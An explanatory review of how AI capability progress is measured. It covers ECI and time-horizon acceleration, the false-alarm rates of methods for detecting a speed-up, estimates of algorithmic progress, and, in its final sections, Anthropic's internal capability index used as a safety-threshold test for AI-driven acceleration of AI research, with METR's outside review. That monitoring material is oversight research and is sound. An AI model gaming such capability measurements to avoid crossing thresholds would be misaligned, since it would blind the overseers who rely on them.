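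They prepared each series in four ways: the record-setters, the numbered releases, the best value available on each day, and a daily series that rose in a straight line from one record to the next. When companies release models more often, a plot with one point per release can make progress look faster even if the models improve at the same rate. The straight-line series guards against this error.

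The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models predicted best. In this fit, reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. But several curves with a steadily rising rate also did well on individual measures. All these fits are similar over the past data, but their forecasts differ greatly. The two straight lines imply a constant rate from now on, while the hyperbola goes to infinity at a finite date. The evidence for acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular forecast based on it.

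The list of curves also reflects some hindsight. By April 2026, the researchers knew that reasoning models had mattered, so they included a curve that changes when those models appear. A forecaster in mid-2024 would not have known to include it. Testing on later data doesn't correct for this, because the researchers had seen the whole series before they chose the curves.

Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single line predicted them best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent reinforcement learning on this kind of task. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a moderate change.

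The measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers. Developers can use the same checks in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI acknowledges that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check.

### Could the ECI and the time horizon share an artefact?

The ECI and METR's time horizon both began rising faster in 2024, and many people treat this agreement as confirmation that AI progress accelerated. Critics argue that both measures could have sped up even if the models had kept improving at a constant rate, because both link easier tests to harder ones whose scores rise more for the same improvement.

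In the ECI, this could happen as the best models moved from older benchmarks to newer ones. One critic found that the fitted slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. The program fits a separate slope for each benchmark but uses the same S-shaped curve for all of them. If that shape is somewhat wrong, the scale may stretch around the point where newer benchmarks replace older ones. The newer benchmarks may also favor the particular skills of reasoning models.

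METR's original suite also joins tasks that take people a few seconds to much longer ones. A long task usually involves many steps, so a small gain in reliability on each step has a larger effect on it. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten independent steps rises from 35% to 60%. METR fits one curve, with one steepness, to short and long tasks together. The critic found that the models' overall success rate began to rise faster at about 25%, which is roughly the point where none of the shortest tasks are left to solve.

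The other two measures also fit this explanation. The mathematics index, which relies mostly on newer tests, accelerated, while WeirdML V2, a single benchmark with no such join, did not. But this pattern also fits Epoch AI's explanation that reinforcement learning helped mainly with mathematics and ordinary programming.

Epoch AI's April 2026 report predates this objection, and its checks cover release frequency and the choice of models instead. The faster trend continued into 2026, but that doesn't resolve the objection either, because a stretched part of the scale would keep making progress look fast for as long as models' scores remained in it.

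The best reply is that stretching a scale can't change the order of models. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 had an ECI of 142.7, while the best non-reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had 135.2. The two were released within a week of each other. A distorted scale might exaggerate the 7.5-point gap, but it could not have put o1 ahead if the two models had done equally well on the same tests. So reasoning models brought a real improvement on these benchmarks, whatever its size on an undistorted scale.

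This reply doesn't rule out an effect from the choice of tests, and METR's data suggest there was one. On the ECI, o1 was 8.4 points ahead of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Time horizon doubles about every 5 ECI points, so o1's should have been roughly three times as long as Claude's. METR measured 39 minutes for o1 (interval 18 to 84) and 30 minutes for Claude (14 to 59), a ratio of only 1.3. Both estimates are imprecise, and the two measures may have used different thinking levels. Still, part of o1's lead on the ECI probably came from the tests' emphasis on the kinds of problem it was best at.

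The time horizon also shows a smaller speed-up than the ECI. Epoch AI found that the time horizon's growth accelerated by 40% in October 2024, compared with 90% for the ECI. Kwa and colleagues had identified a possible fall in the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to four, which is a speed-up of 75%. Refitting the ECI using only benchmarks with informative scores for models from both before and after 2024 would test the objection more directly. If the bend became much smaller, the join between old and new tests would be a likely cause. For now, there is good evidence of a real improvement in mathematics and programming, but a near-doubling in the speed of general progress is considerably less certain.

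### How quickly could analysts detect the next acceleration?

Some researchers expect AI systems to speed up AI research, so an early warning of faster progress would be valuable. Ho and colleagues tested whether a series like theirs could provide one. They used simulated data so that they could compare the method's results with a known rate of progress.

In a typical simulation, the researchers generated 600 models spread over ten years. True capability rose at a constant rate until the start of 2027 and then two, four or eight times as fast. The difficulty of the 30 benchmarks kept rising at the original rate. Each model received scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discarded scores near 0% or 100%. They then fitted the capability scale, selected the leading models and looked for a break, much as they did with the real data. They counted an acceleration as detected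 if the slope after the break exceeded the earlier slope by a chosen factor.

With moderate random error, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months when all models accelerated. The amount of error mattered most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

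But in simulations of constant progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of runs. The rate varied from 14% to 54%, depending on the amount of error and the length of the period.

A false-alarm rate of 38% makes a single alarm weak evidence. Suppose the chance of a real doubling in a given period is 10% and the method never misses one. Out of 1,000 such periods, it would correctly report 100 accelerations and falsely report 342, so only 23% of its alarms would be right. With a false-alarm rate of 14%, the figure would be 44%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method alongside other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

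A change in speed is hard to detect largely because few models set new records. Epoch AI's reasoning series has 13 record-setters in 21 months, or about two every three months. At 14 points a year, the best models should gain 3.5 points in three months, and at double that rate they would gain 7. This 3.5-point difference is not much larger than the 2.3 points by which the top scorer among five equally capable models tends to be overrated. After a year, the difference would be 14 points, and such errors would matter much less.

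Real data are probably harder to interpret than the simulated data. The simulated scores followed the same S-curve that the researchers then fitted, and the missing scores were missing at random. The simulations also included no contamination and no shift towards tests that suited the newest models. The method can also miss a change that people consider important. The 1.95-fold speed-up in the real data, for example, did not reach the twofold threshold.

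An analyst can reduce false alarms by requiring a larger change or waiting for more models, but either makes a real acceleration take longer to confirm. The right balance depends on how much harm a false alarm or a late detection would do. An early, unreliable signal could be enough to justify a small step such as running more tests, but a decision to halt a training run would need better evidence.

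### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Hindsight can't influence a forecasting test if the analyst fixes the data and the method in advance. Ho and colleagues ran a retrospective version, fitting a line to the models available at the start of September 2024 and extending it over the following year. The forecast was slightly too low, and it fell further below the actual results when they included data from before 2023. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They had deliberately chosen a cut-off just before reasoning models appeared, so this was close to a worst case for a straight line.

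The size of such a forecasting error also depends on where the trend line starts. In Epoch AI's September 2026 values, a line through the five record-setters from GPT-4 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicts an ECI of 131 for August 2025. Adding LLaMA-65B, a weak model from early 2023, to the start of the line raises the prediction to 140. GPT-5 actually reached 150, so both predictions were too low and missed the acceleration.

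Epoch AI's September 2026 trend did better. Its data ended on September 1, and the latest record-setting model in them was Claude Fable 5, released on June 9. The trend predicted a score of 165.3 for September 3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. The interval allows for uncertainty in the ECI values and for the scatter of models around the line. GPT-6 Astra came out that day and scored 167 according to Epoch AI, though Lee's article gives 166. Using Epoch AI's score, the trend was 1.7 points too low, or about six weeks of progress.

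The forecast was correct, but it was easy to get right. Starting from Fable 5's 162.5, a return to the old rate of about 6 points a year would have led to 164 by September 3, and a doubling of the recent rate to 28 points a year would have led to 169. Both values are inside the interval, so Astra's result could not have distinguished a sharp slowdown from a sharp acceleration.

A longer forecast is a better test. Extending Epoch AI's broken line, fitted to data through December 2025, gives about 166.5 for the same day, more than nine months after the last record-setting model in the fit. This is very close to Astra's value and supports a roughly constant rate of progress over that period. Part of the agreement may be luck, because a model's value can change between editions of the data by more than the gap between this forecast and Astra's value. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 154.0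 in the earlier data to 153.1 in September 2026.

Claude Fable 5.2, a later Anthropic model, may be a more serious challenge to the trend. Its ECI is 174, according to an unconfirmed figure. The September trend predicts 167.7 for November 5, with an interval from 164.2 to 173.7, and the upper limit does not pass 174 until November 12. If the figure is right, the model is more than 6 points above the trend line, or over five months ahead of it. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi judged it no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday uses but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks, which would be consistent with a large gain on the hardest benchmarks.

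One model just outside a 90% interval does not establish a new acceleration. Even if the trend is unchanged and the interval is accurate, one new record in twenty should be above the upper limit, and people are most likely to notice those records. The comparison may also be inconsistent, because the value of 174 may come from Epoch AI's new Bayesian method, while the trend line was fitted to values from the old method.

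A fair test would take every value from a single edition. An analyst would refit the line to the new edition's values for the record-setters up to June 2026, leaving out Astra and Fable 5.2, and calculate a new prediction interval. If both models were above the refitted line, and the next few records were too, the case for a faster trend would be much stronger.

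## Separating more compute from better methods

Capability rises partly because developers use more training compute and partly because better methods and data let them get more from the same compute. To separate the two causes, Ho and colleagues write a model's capability as

$$C = k\,\log F + b$$

where *F* is training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The return to compute, *k*, sets how much capability rises when compute is multiplied by a given factor. The quality of the methods, *b*, covers everything else, including the training data.

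Suppose *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year while *k* stays the same. A developer can then match last year's capability with less compute, and the saving is

$$\frac{F_{\text{old}}}{F_{\text{new}}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta b}{k}\right)$$

This ratio is the usual measure of algorithmic progress.

### Estimating the return to compute, then the methods

Ho and colleagues first estimated *k* from families of models that one developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Because the methods are the same within a family, the slope of capability against log compute is *k*. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta, with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.39 capability units, or about 9 ECI points.

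With *k* fixed, they calculated *b* for the other models that had a compute estimate, excluding distilled models, and tracked it over time. Among the remaining record-setting models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which means the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9 each year.

The result also implies that, of the 0.55 units that record-setting models gained each year, about 0.30 came from better methods and 0.25 from more compute. At *k* = 0.168, a gain of 0.25 units requires 4.5 times as much compute, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year.

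The three families give very different answers:

| Family | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Less compute each year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7–50× |

LLaMA 3.1's small *k* raises its estimate in two ways. If *b* still rose by 0.30 a year, lowering *k* from 0.18 to 0.12 would increase the saving from 5 to 12 times. But a smaller *k* also means that compute explains less of the past gains, so the estimated rise in *b* grows to 0.40, and the saving goes above 20. (The rounded values in the table give 28.)

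Both effects are visible in one formula. If capability rises by *g* a year while compute grows by a factor *G*, the yearly saving is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta b}{k}\right) = \frac{\exp(g/k)}{G}$$

With *g* = 0.55 and *G* = 4.5, the formula gives 4.7, 3.5 and 22 for the three families, close to the published figures. Those figures therefore differ almost entirely because of *k*.

Ho and colleagues don't know why *k* is so low for LLaMA 3.1. They are suspicious of this result but had no strong reason to exclude it. As far as they know, Meta did not distill the smaller models. But Meta did use its 405B model to improve them during post-training. This would make them more capable without adding to their recorded compute, which would flatten the slope. With only the two older families, *k* would average 0.19 and the saving would be about fourfold.

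### Why other ways of fitting the same data disagree

Ho and colleagues also tried several alternatives:

| Method | *k* | Less compute each year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three families | 0.168 | 6× | 1–50× |
| With distilled models and a fourth family | 0.1625 | 5× | – |
| All models pooled, capability records | 0.22 | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| All models pooled, efficiency records | 0.22 | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× |
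| Compute and date in one regression | about 0.12 | 20× | 7–40× |
| Direct matching of models | not used | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

A model sets an efficiency record if its *b* is higher than that of any earlier model, whatever its capability. Using these records instead of the capability records also raises the main estimate from 6 to 9 times a year, partly because a model is more likely to set an efficiency record if its compute is underestimated or its capability is overestimated.

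The pooled estimate takes *k* from one line fitted to every model with a compute figure. This uses far more data than three families, but later models tend to have both more compute and better methods. The line is therefore steeper than it would be for a single recipe, and some of the gain from better methods is counted as a return to compute. Ho and colleagues expect the pooled estimate to understate algorithmic progress for that reason.

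**Regression on compute and date.** Adding release date to the regression is meant to prevent this:

$$C = k\,\log F + b\,(Y - Y_0)$$

Here *b* is the yearly gain from methods, *Y* is the release date and *Y*₀ is the earliest date in the data. The estimated *b* was 0.37 units a year. Together with a twentyfold saving, this implies that *k* is about 0.12.

Training compute and release date rise together, which makes their effects on capability hard to separate. If every model used exactly five times as much compute as those of the year before, no regression could separate them. In practice, the estimate depends on models whose recorded compute is unusually high or low for their release date. These include small models that benefited from larger ones and models whose compute estimate is wrong.

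Random errors in compute estimates make *k* too small, because they spread the models out along the compute axis without changing their capability. Suppose models of the same date vary in compute with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the true value, the accuracy Epoch AI grades as "Likely". The regression would then underestimate *k* by about 27%, giving 0.123 if the true value were 0.168. With that lower value, the formula above would give a twentyfold saving instead of a sixfold one. Such errors alone could account for the difference between the regression and the main estimate. They also flatten the pooled line, so the pooled estimate isn't a reliable lower limit.

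A distilled model looks more efficient than it is because its recorded training compute excludes what was used to train the larger model it learned from. Even so, adding distilled models and the Qwen 2.5 family to the sample barely changed the main estimate. Developers often don't disclose distillation, so the original sample probably included some distilled models too.

The most intuitive method, **direct matching**, doesn't need *k*. Ho and colleagues sorted models into bands 0.3 capability units wide and measured how quickly the lowest compute used in each band fell. Their estimates ranged from 2 to 400 times less compute a year, and they consider these estimates quite unreliable.

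One problem is the width of the bands. At *k* = 0.168, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to a sixfold difference in compute. A later model at the bottom of a band could therefore use a sixth as much compute as an earlier one at the top without any improvement in methods. Short intervals between releases cause even larger errors. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, compute requirements would fall in a year by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million.

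The result of direct matching also depends on the capability level chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* illustrates this with a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. An easier target would have made methods seem less important, because early models would soon have reached it with more compute. If the target had been much harder, no realistic amount of compute would have been enough for the early models, and methods would have seemed to explain almost everything.

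### The 2024 estimate

Forecasters often use an older estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), an earlier paper with the same first author, which covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the 2024 estimate as a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or a factor of 2.7 a year.

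The 2024 paper measured performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The model in *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from a standard scaling law in which loss *L* falls as the number of parameters *N* and the amount of training data *D* increase:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{n(Y-Y_0)}, \quad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{d(Y-Y_0)}$$

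*E* is the loss that no model can avoid. Better methods have the same effect as enlarging the model and its data set by percentages that grow at constant yearly rates, *n* for the model and *d* for the data set. The paper concluded that growth in compute had contributed even more than better methods.

This approach has its own bias, because it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that developers may choose their compute according to how good their methods are. If those with the best methods also train the largest models, the analysis attributes some of their advantage to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates progress if efficient developers tend to have little compute, as DeepSeek's reputation suggests. The correction could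 be large, since the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the 2024 estimate, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

The 2024 and 2025 estimates also measure different things. The 2024 estimate uses loss, which reflects only pre-training, while the 2025 estimate uses benchmark scores, which post-training also improves. The higher 2025 figure therefore doesn't show that methods began to improve faster.

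### Catching up and moving the frontier

Researchers can use estimates of algorithmic progress to answer two questions. The first is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls, which matters to anyone worried about how soon a dangerous capability will take little compute to reach. The second is how much the best models would still improve through better methods if compute stopped growing.

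Catching up to the best existing models is probably easier than surpassing them. A developer that is catching up knows that the goal is achievable and may be able to train on an existing model's output, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and used 3% of the compute. But distilling existing models does little to produce a model more capable than any of them.

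The best-known catch-up estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The team measured capability with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and used Epoch AI's compute estimates. For each of a dozen scores from 5 to 60, it tracked the lowest compute that any model had needed to reach that score. This compute fell 60-fold per year by a weighted average of the slopes, and 16-fold by the median. MIRI's overall judgement is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

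The 60-fold figure depends heavily on a single score threshold. In the full results of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, most thresholds give estimates between 5 and 30 times a year, but a score of 45 gives nearly 30,000. Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with much less compute. The gap in compute reflects how the two companies train models, since methods can't have improved tenfold in a week. Removing this threshold lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25. The median is more reliable because one extreme estimate barely affects it.

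Noisy compute estimates also push this method's results upwards, because it always selects the model with the lowest estimate. If five models used the same compute and their estimates had "Likely" accuracy, the lowest estimate would be about five times too low on average. As more models reach a given score, the lowest estimate tends to fall even without better methods. An early version of MIRI's analysis gave a 200-fold result because two models had wrong entries in the database.

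One of MIRI's own checks avoids some of these problems. It compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba released about seven and a half months later. The newer model did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to a 40-fold reduction in compute a year. But it is a reasoning model that writes much longer answers, so running it takes more compute, which offsets part of the saving in training.

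MIRI also forecast that by September 29, 2026, some model would score 65 on the index with about a twentieth of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Checking this forecast requires scores on the 2025 version of the index, because Artificial Analysis has since made the index's tests harder.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates shared improvements in methods from differences between developers. It analyzes 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. The regression includes compute, three release periods and a separate effect for each major developer. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last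 periods, or a factor of about 3.5 per year.

Compute efficiency varied more between developers than between periods. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Within the same company, after allowing for release date, a model near the top of the efficiency range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom. With differences this large, an estimate from a handful of models can easily reflect who made them more than when they were released.

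The same data show how catching up differs from advancing the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15%, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. But at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute.

That last finding probably overstates the role of compute. In the data behind it, the compute of the best model grew almost 5,000-fold in about two years, whereas growth of fivefold a year would give only 25-fold. The comparison starts from Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the much larger GPT-4. If compute rose by less, better methods would account for more of the improvement.

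Prices suggest slower catch-up than MIRI's figures do. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a given benchmark score with open-weight models fell about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with the 2024 estimate and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold. Prices reflect the efficiency of running a model, while the 2024 estimate reflects the efficiency of training one, which weakens the agreement as evidence.

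Epoch AI's newsletter estimates from all this evidence that better methods, including post-training, reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. This wide range is reasonable, since a reduction of several times a year is well supported but the data do not justify choosing one figure within the range for a forecast.

### Do better methods help more at larger scale?

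If methods became ten times as efficient each year, they would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds it hard to explain a gain that large by changes in model design, because the two models are fairly similar in design. Better training data may explain much of the gain. Another possibility is that a few design changes save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

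Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the second explanation by training small models with and without particular innovations and comparing the compute needed to reach the same loss. Together, these innovations cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, much less than the 21.7 they got by multiplying the individual savings. Even after adding savings that other researchers had reported, they could explain less than a hundredfold improvement at small scale, whereas the 2024 paper's trend implies a 22,000-fold improvement from 2012 to 2023.

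They then compared two designs at several sizes. LSTMs were the standard design for language models before 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, which almost all current models use. In both cases loss fell as a power of compute, but faster for transformers:

$$L - 1.9 \propto F^{-0.093}\ \text{(transformer)}, \qquad L - 1.9 \propto F^{-0.067}\ \text{(LSTM)}$$

The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. But most later improvements to the transformer saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

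Extending these curves to the compute of 2023 gives a total saving of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. It has three parts:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers;
- 3.7-fold from dividing compute better between model size and training data;
- 2.6-fold from everything else they included.

The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. Much of the apparently steady progress may therefore come from the growing benefit of two old inventions rather than from a stream of new ones.

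The extrapolation is the weak point because the largest LSTM runs used roughly 10¹⁷ operations, while the 2023 figure is for 1.3 × 10²², about five orders of magnitude more. Even with the curves fixed to the experimental results at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would be 485-fold if the true difference between the exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test the effect of better data, and their study covers only the period before reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that capability has recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explain more easily than scale-dependent designs do.

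If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by 63% a year as training runs get larger, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, which amounts to no progress over time.

This matters for forecasts that assume compute stops growing. Under the equation *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, better methods would still add about 0.3 units a year. But if most of the past rise in *b* came from using old designs at larger scale, much of that rise would end too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the dependence on scale as conclusively established, which seems too strong for a result that relies on such a long extrapolation.

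### What the data cannot settle

Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods raise *b* but do not change *k*, so they reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Suppose instead that a new method raises *k* from 0.15 to 0.18 and makes no difference at 10²² operations. Matching a model trained with the new method on 10²⁴ operations would then take 2.5 times as much compute with the old method, and matching one trained on 10²⁶ operations would take 6.3 times as much.

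The saving would then also depend on whether the comparison starts from the old model or the new one, a problem that *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises. In the same example, the new method could match an old model trained on 10²⁶ operations with 4.6 times less compute, not 6.3. The saving is the same from both starting points only when *k* stays the same.

To test whether *k* has changed, researchers would need model families from different years, each trained with one recipe over a wide range of compute. The three LLaMA families can't show whether it has. Their *k* values were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, in order of release, but a real change in the return to compute would be hard to distinguish from the effect of the help that the smallest LLaMA 3.1 models received. Ho and colleagues also lacked leading models at sufficiently different scales.

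Most compute figures leave out some or all of post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. If uncounted reinforcement learning grew in one year from almost nothing to half of a model's total compute, recorded compute would be half the true figure, and a true threefold gain in compute efficiency that year would look sixfold. Developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to correct this.

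Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models reduced the training compute needed for a given score on science and mathematics tests roughly tenfold. At *k* = 0.168, GPT-5 would have needed 20 times as much compute as GPT-4.5 to gain its 12-point lead with unchanged methods. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, so the equation attributes more than the whole gain to better methods.

**How to count computation during use.** Some of GPT-5's gain came from letting the model think for longer before answering, which doesn't appear in *F* at all. One remedy would be to add a term for the compute *I* used per answer:

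$$C = k\,\log F + r\,\log I + b$$

Estimating *r* would require scores for the same model at several thinking budgets on many benchmarks. Even then, a single value of *r* may not be enough, because the benefit of more thinking can depend on the harness, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

Whether to adjust for the compute a model uses to answer depends on the purpose. MIRI used each model's score at its highest thinking level because running a model usually costs little compared with what a determined attacker could spend. As one example, it cites a study in which AI-written cyberattacks cost about $24 per success. For a company that runs a model millions of times a day, a cheaper training run may not save money if each answer costs more.

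## A laboratory's own series used as a safety test

AI models increasingly help researchers develop better methods. If each model speeds up work on the next, capability could rise faster with every generation. Anthropic watches for this with its own capability series, and treats the slope as evidence when it decides whether a model has crossed a safety threshold.

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety document published with the model), the threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its pace of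 progress that is attributable to AI. The index can help measure that pace, but not determine whether AI caused a change in it.

### How Anthropic builds the index

Anthropic introduced its index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The index uses code adapted from Epoch AI. The fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, as on the public scale. The error bars come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks.

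For the trend, Anthropic uses only its record-setting models, each at its best thinking level. It chooses a break date, fits a straight line on either side, and compares the two slopes:

$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{AECI points per year after the break}}{\text{AECI points per year before the break}}$$

Anthropic warns that AECI values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because only a few models and tests link the internal scores to the public ones. A small error in those links could shift or stretch one part of the scale relative to the other. Opus 5 scores 162.1 on Anthropic's index and 161.6 on Epoch AI's, but one model's similar scores are little evidence that a point is the same size on both.

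The slope ratio is less sensitive to errors in the scale. If the slopes are 15 and 30 points a year, stretching the whole scale by 20% makes them 18 and 36, and the ratio is still 2. But stretching only the part with the newest models raises just the second slope to 36, and the ratio becomes 2.4. That part of the scale is also the least certain, because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

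Secret test questions are less likely to end up in training data by accident, and Anthropic can score models that it hasn't released. But outsiders can't look for wrong answer keys, refit the scale without certain tests, or check whether the company trained its models on similar tasks. Anthropic used the benchmarks that its staff regularly track, which it acknowledges is also a selection. Staff presumably track the abilities they are trying to improve, so the index may rise faster than ability at other work.

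### The bend at Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculated the ratio with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The results ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

A late break leaves very few models on the later line. Suppose the earlier slope is 15 points a year, and a new model appears two months after the break with a value 7 points higher. The later slope is then 42 points a year, 2.8 times the earlier one. If the new model's value is 2 points too high, the correct ratio is 2.0. If the break came six months before the new model, the same error would change the ratio by less than 0.3.

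Anthropic also repeated the fit for each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break at first. This precaution is sensible because Ho and colleagues' method often raised false alarms in simulations.

The company accepted that its progress had sped up but concluded that AI had not doubled it. It gave four reasons:

- The people behind the main advances said in interviews that they had made them without much help from AI. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence, and also the hardest to support in public, because the details are confidential.
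- Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models. Its own effect on research would show only in its successors.
- Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power for experiments, so overall progress speeds up by less.
- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution turned out to be exaggerated.

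The third reason can be put into numbers. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, or about fortyfold. If the pace *M* depends on the productivity gain *u* through a simple power law, then

$$M = u^{\varepsilon}, \qquad 40^{\varepsilon} = 2 \;\Rightarrow\; \varepsilon \approx 0.19, \qquad 4^{0.19} \approx 1.3$$

A fourfold gain would therefore speed up progress by about 30%. This depends heavily on the exponent, which outsiders can't check.

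The second reason is correct about Mythos Preview, but it reveals a weakness in the test. If a model's effect shows only in later models, Anthropic can use the slope to confirm an acceleration only after it has begun. Anthropic therefore relied most on its daily experience that the model was far from replacing its researchers. It was still less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

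### Later models and a threshold close to the estimate

Opus 5 did not change the ratio because Anthropic left it out of the trend. Its value of 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) was nominally the company's highest, but Anthropic treated it as level with Mythos 5, at 161.3. Including it would probably have lowered the ratio slightly, because a gain of 0.8 points in about six weeks is slow. Anthropic saw no further acceleration and no jump in internal use of the model. The company concluded that AI was speeding up its work, mostly in engineering, but had not doubled the overall pace.

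By August, Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up from AI was close to the threshold of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, even though it can determine which side of the threshold a model falls on.

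In a May review, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey was small and its questions too coarse. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

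Anthropic's published estimates then rose. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 times in Haiku 5.5's.

### METR's assessment

The most detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute by area, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive.

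METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI values had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

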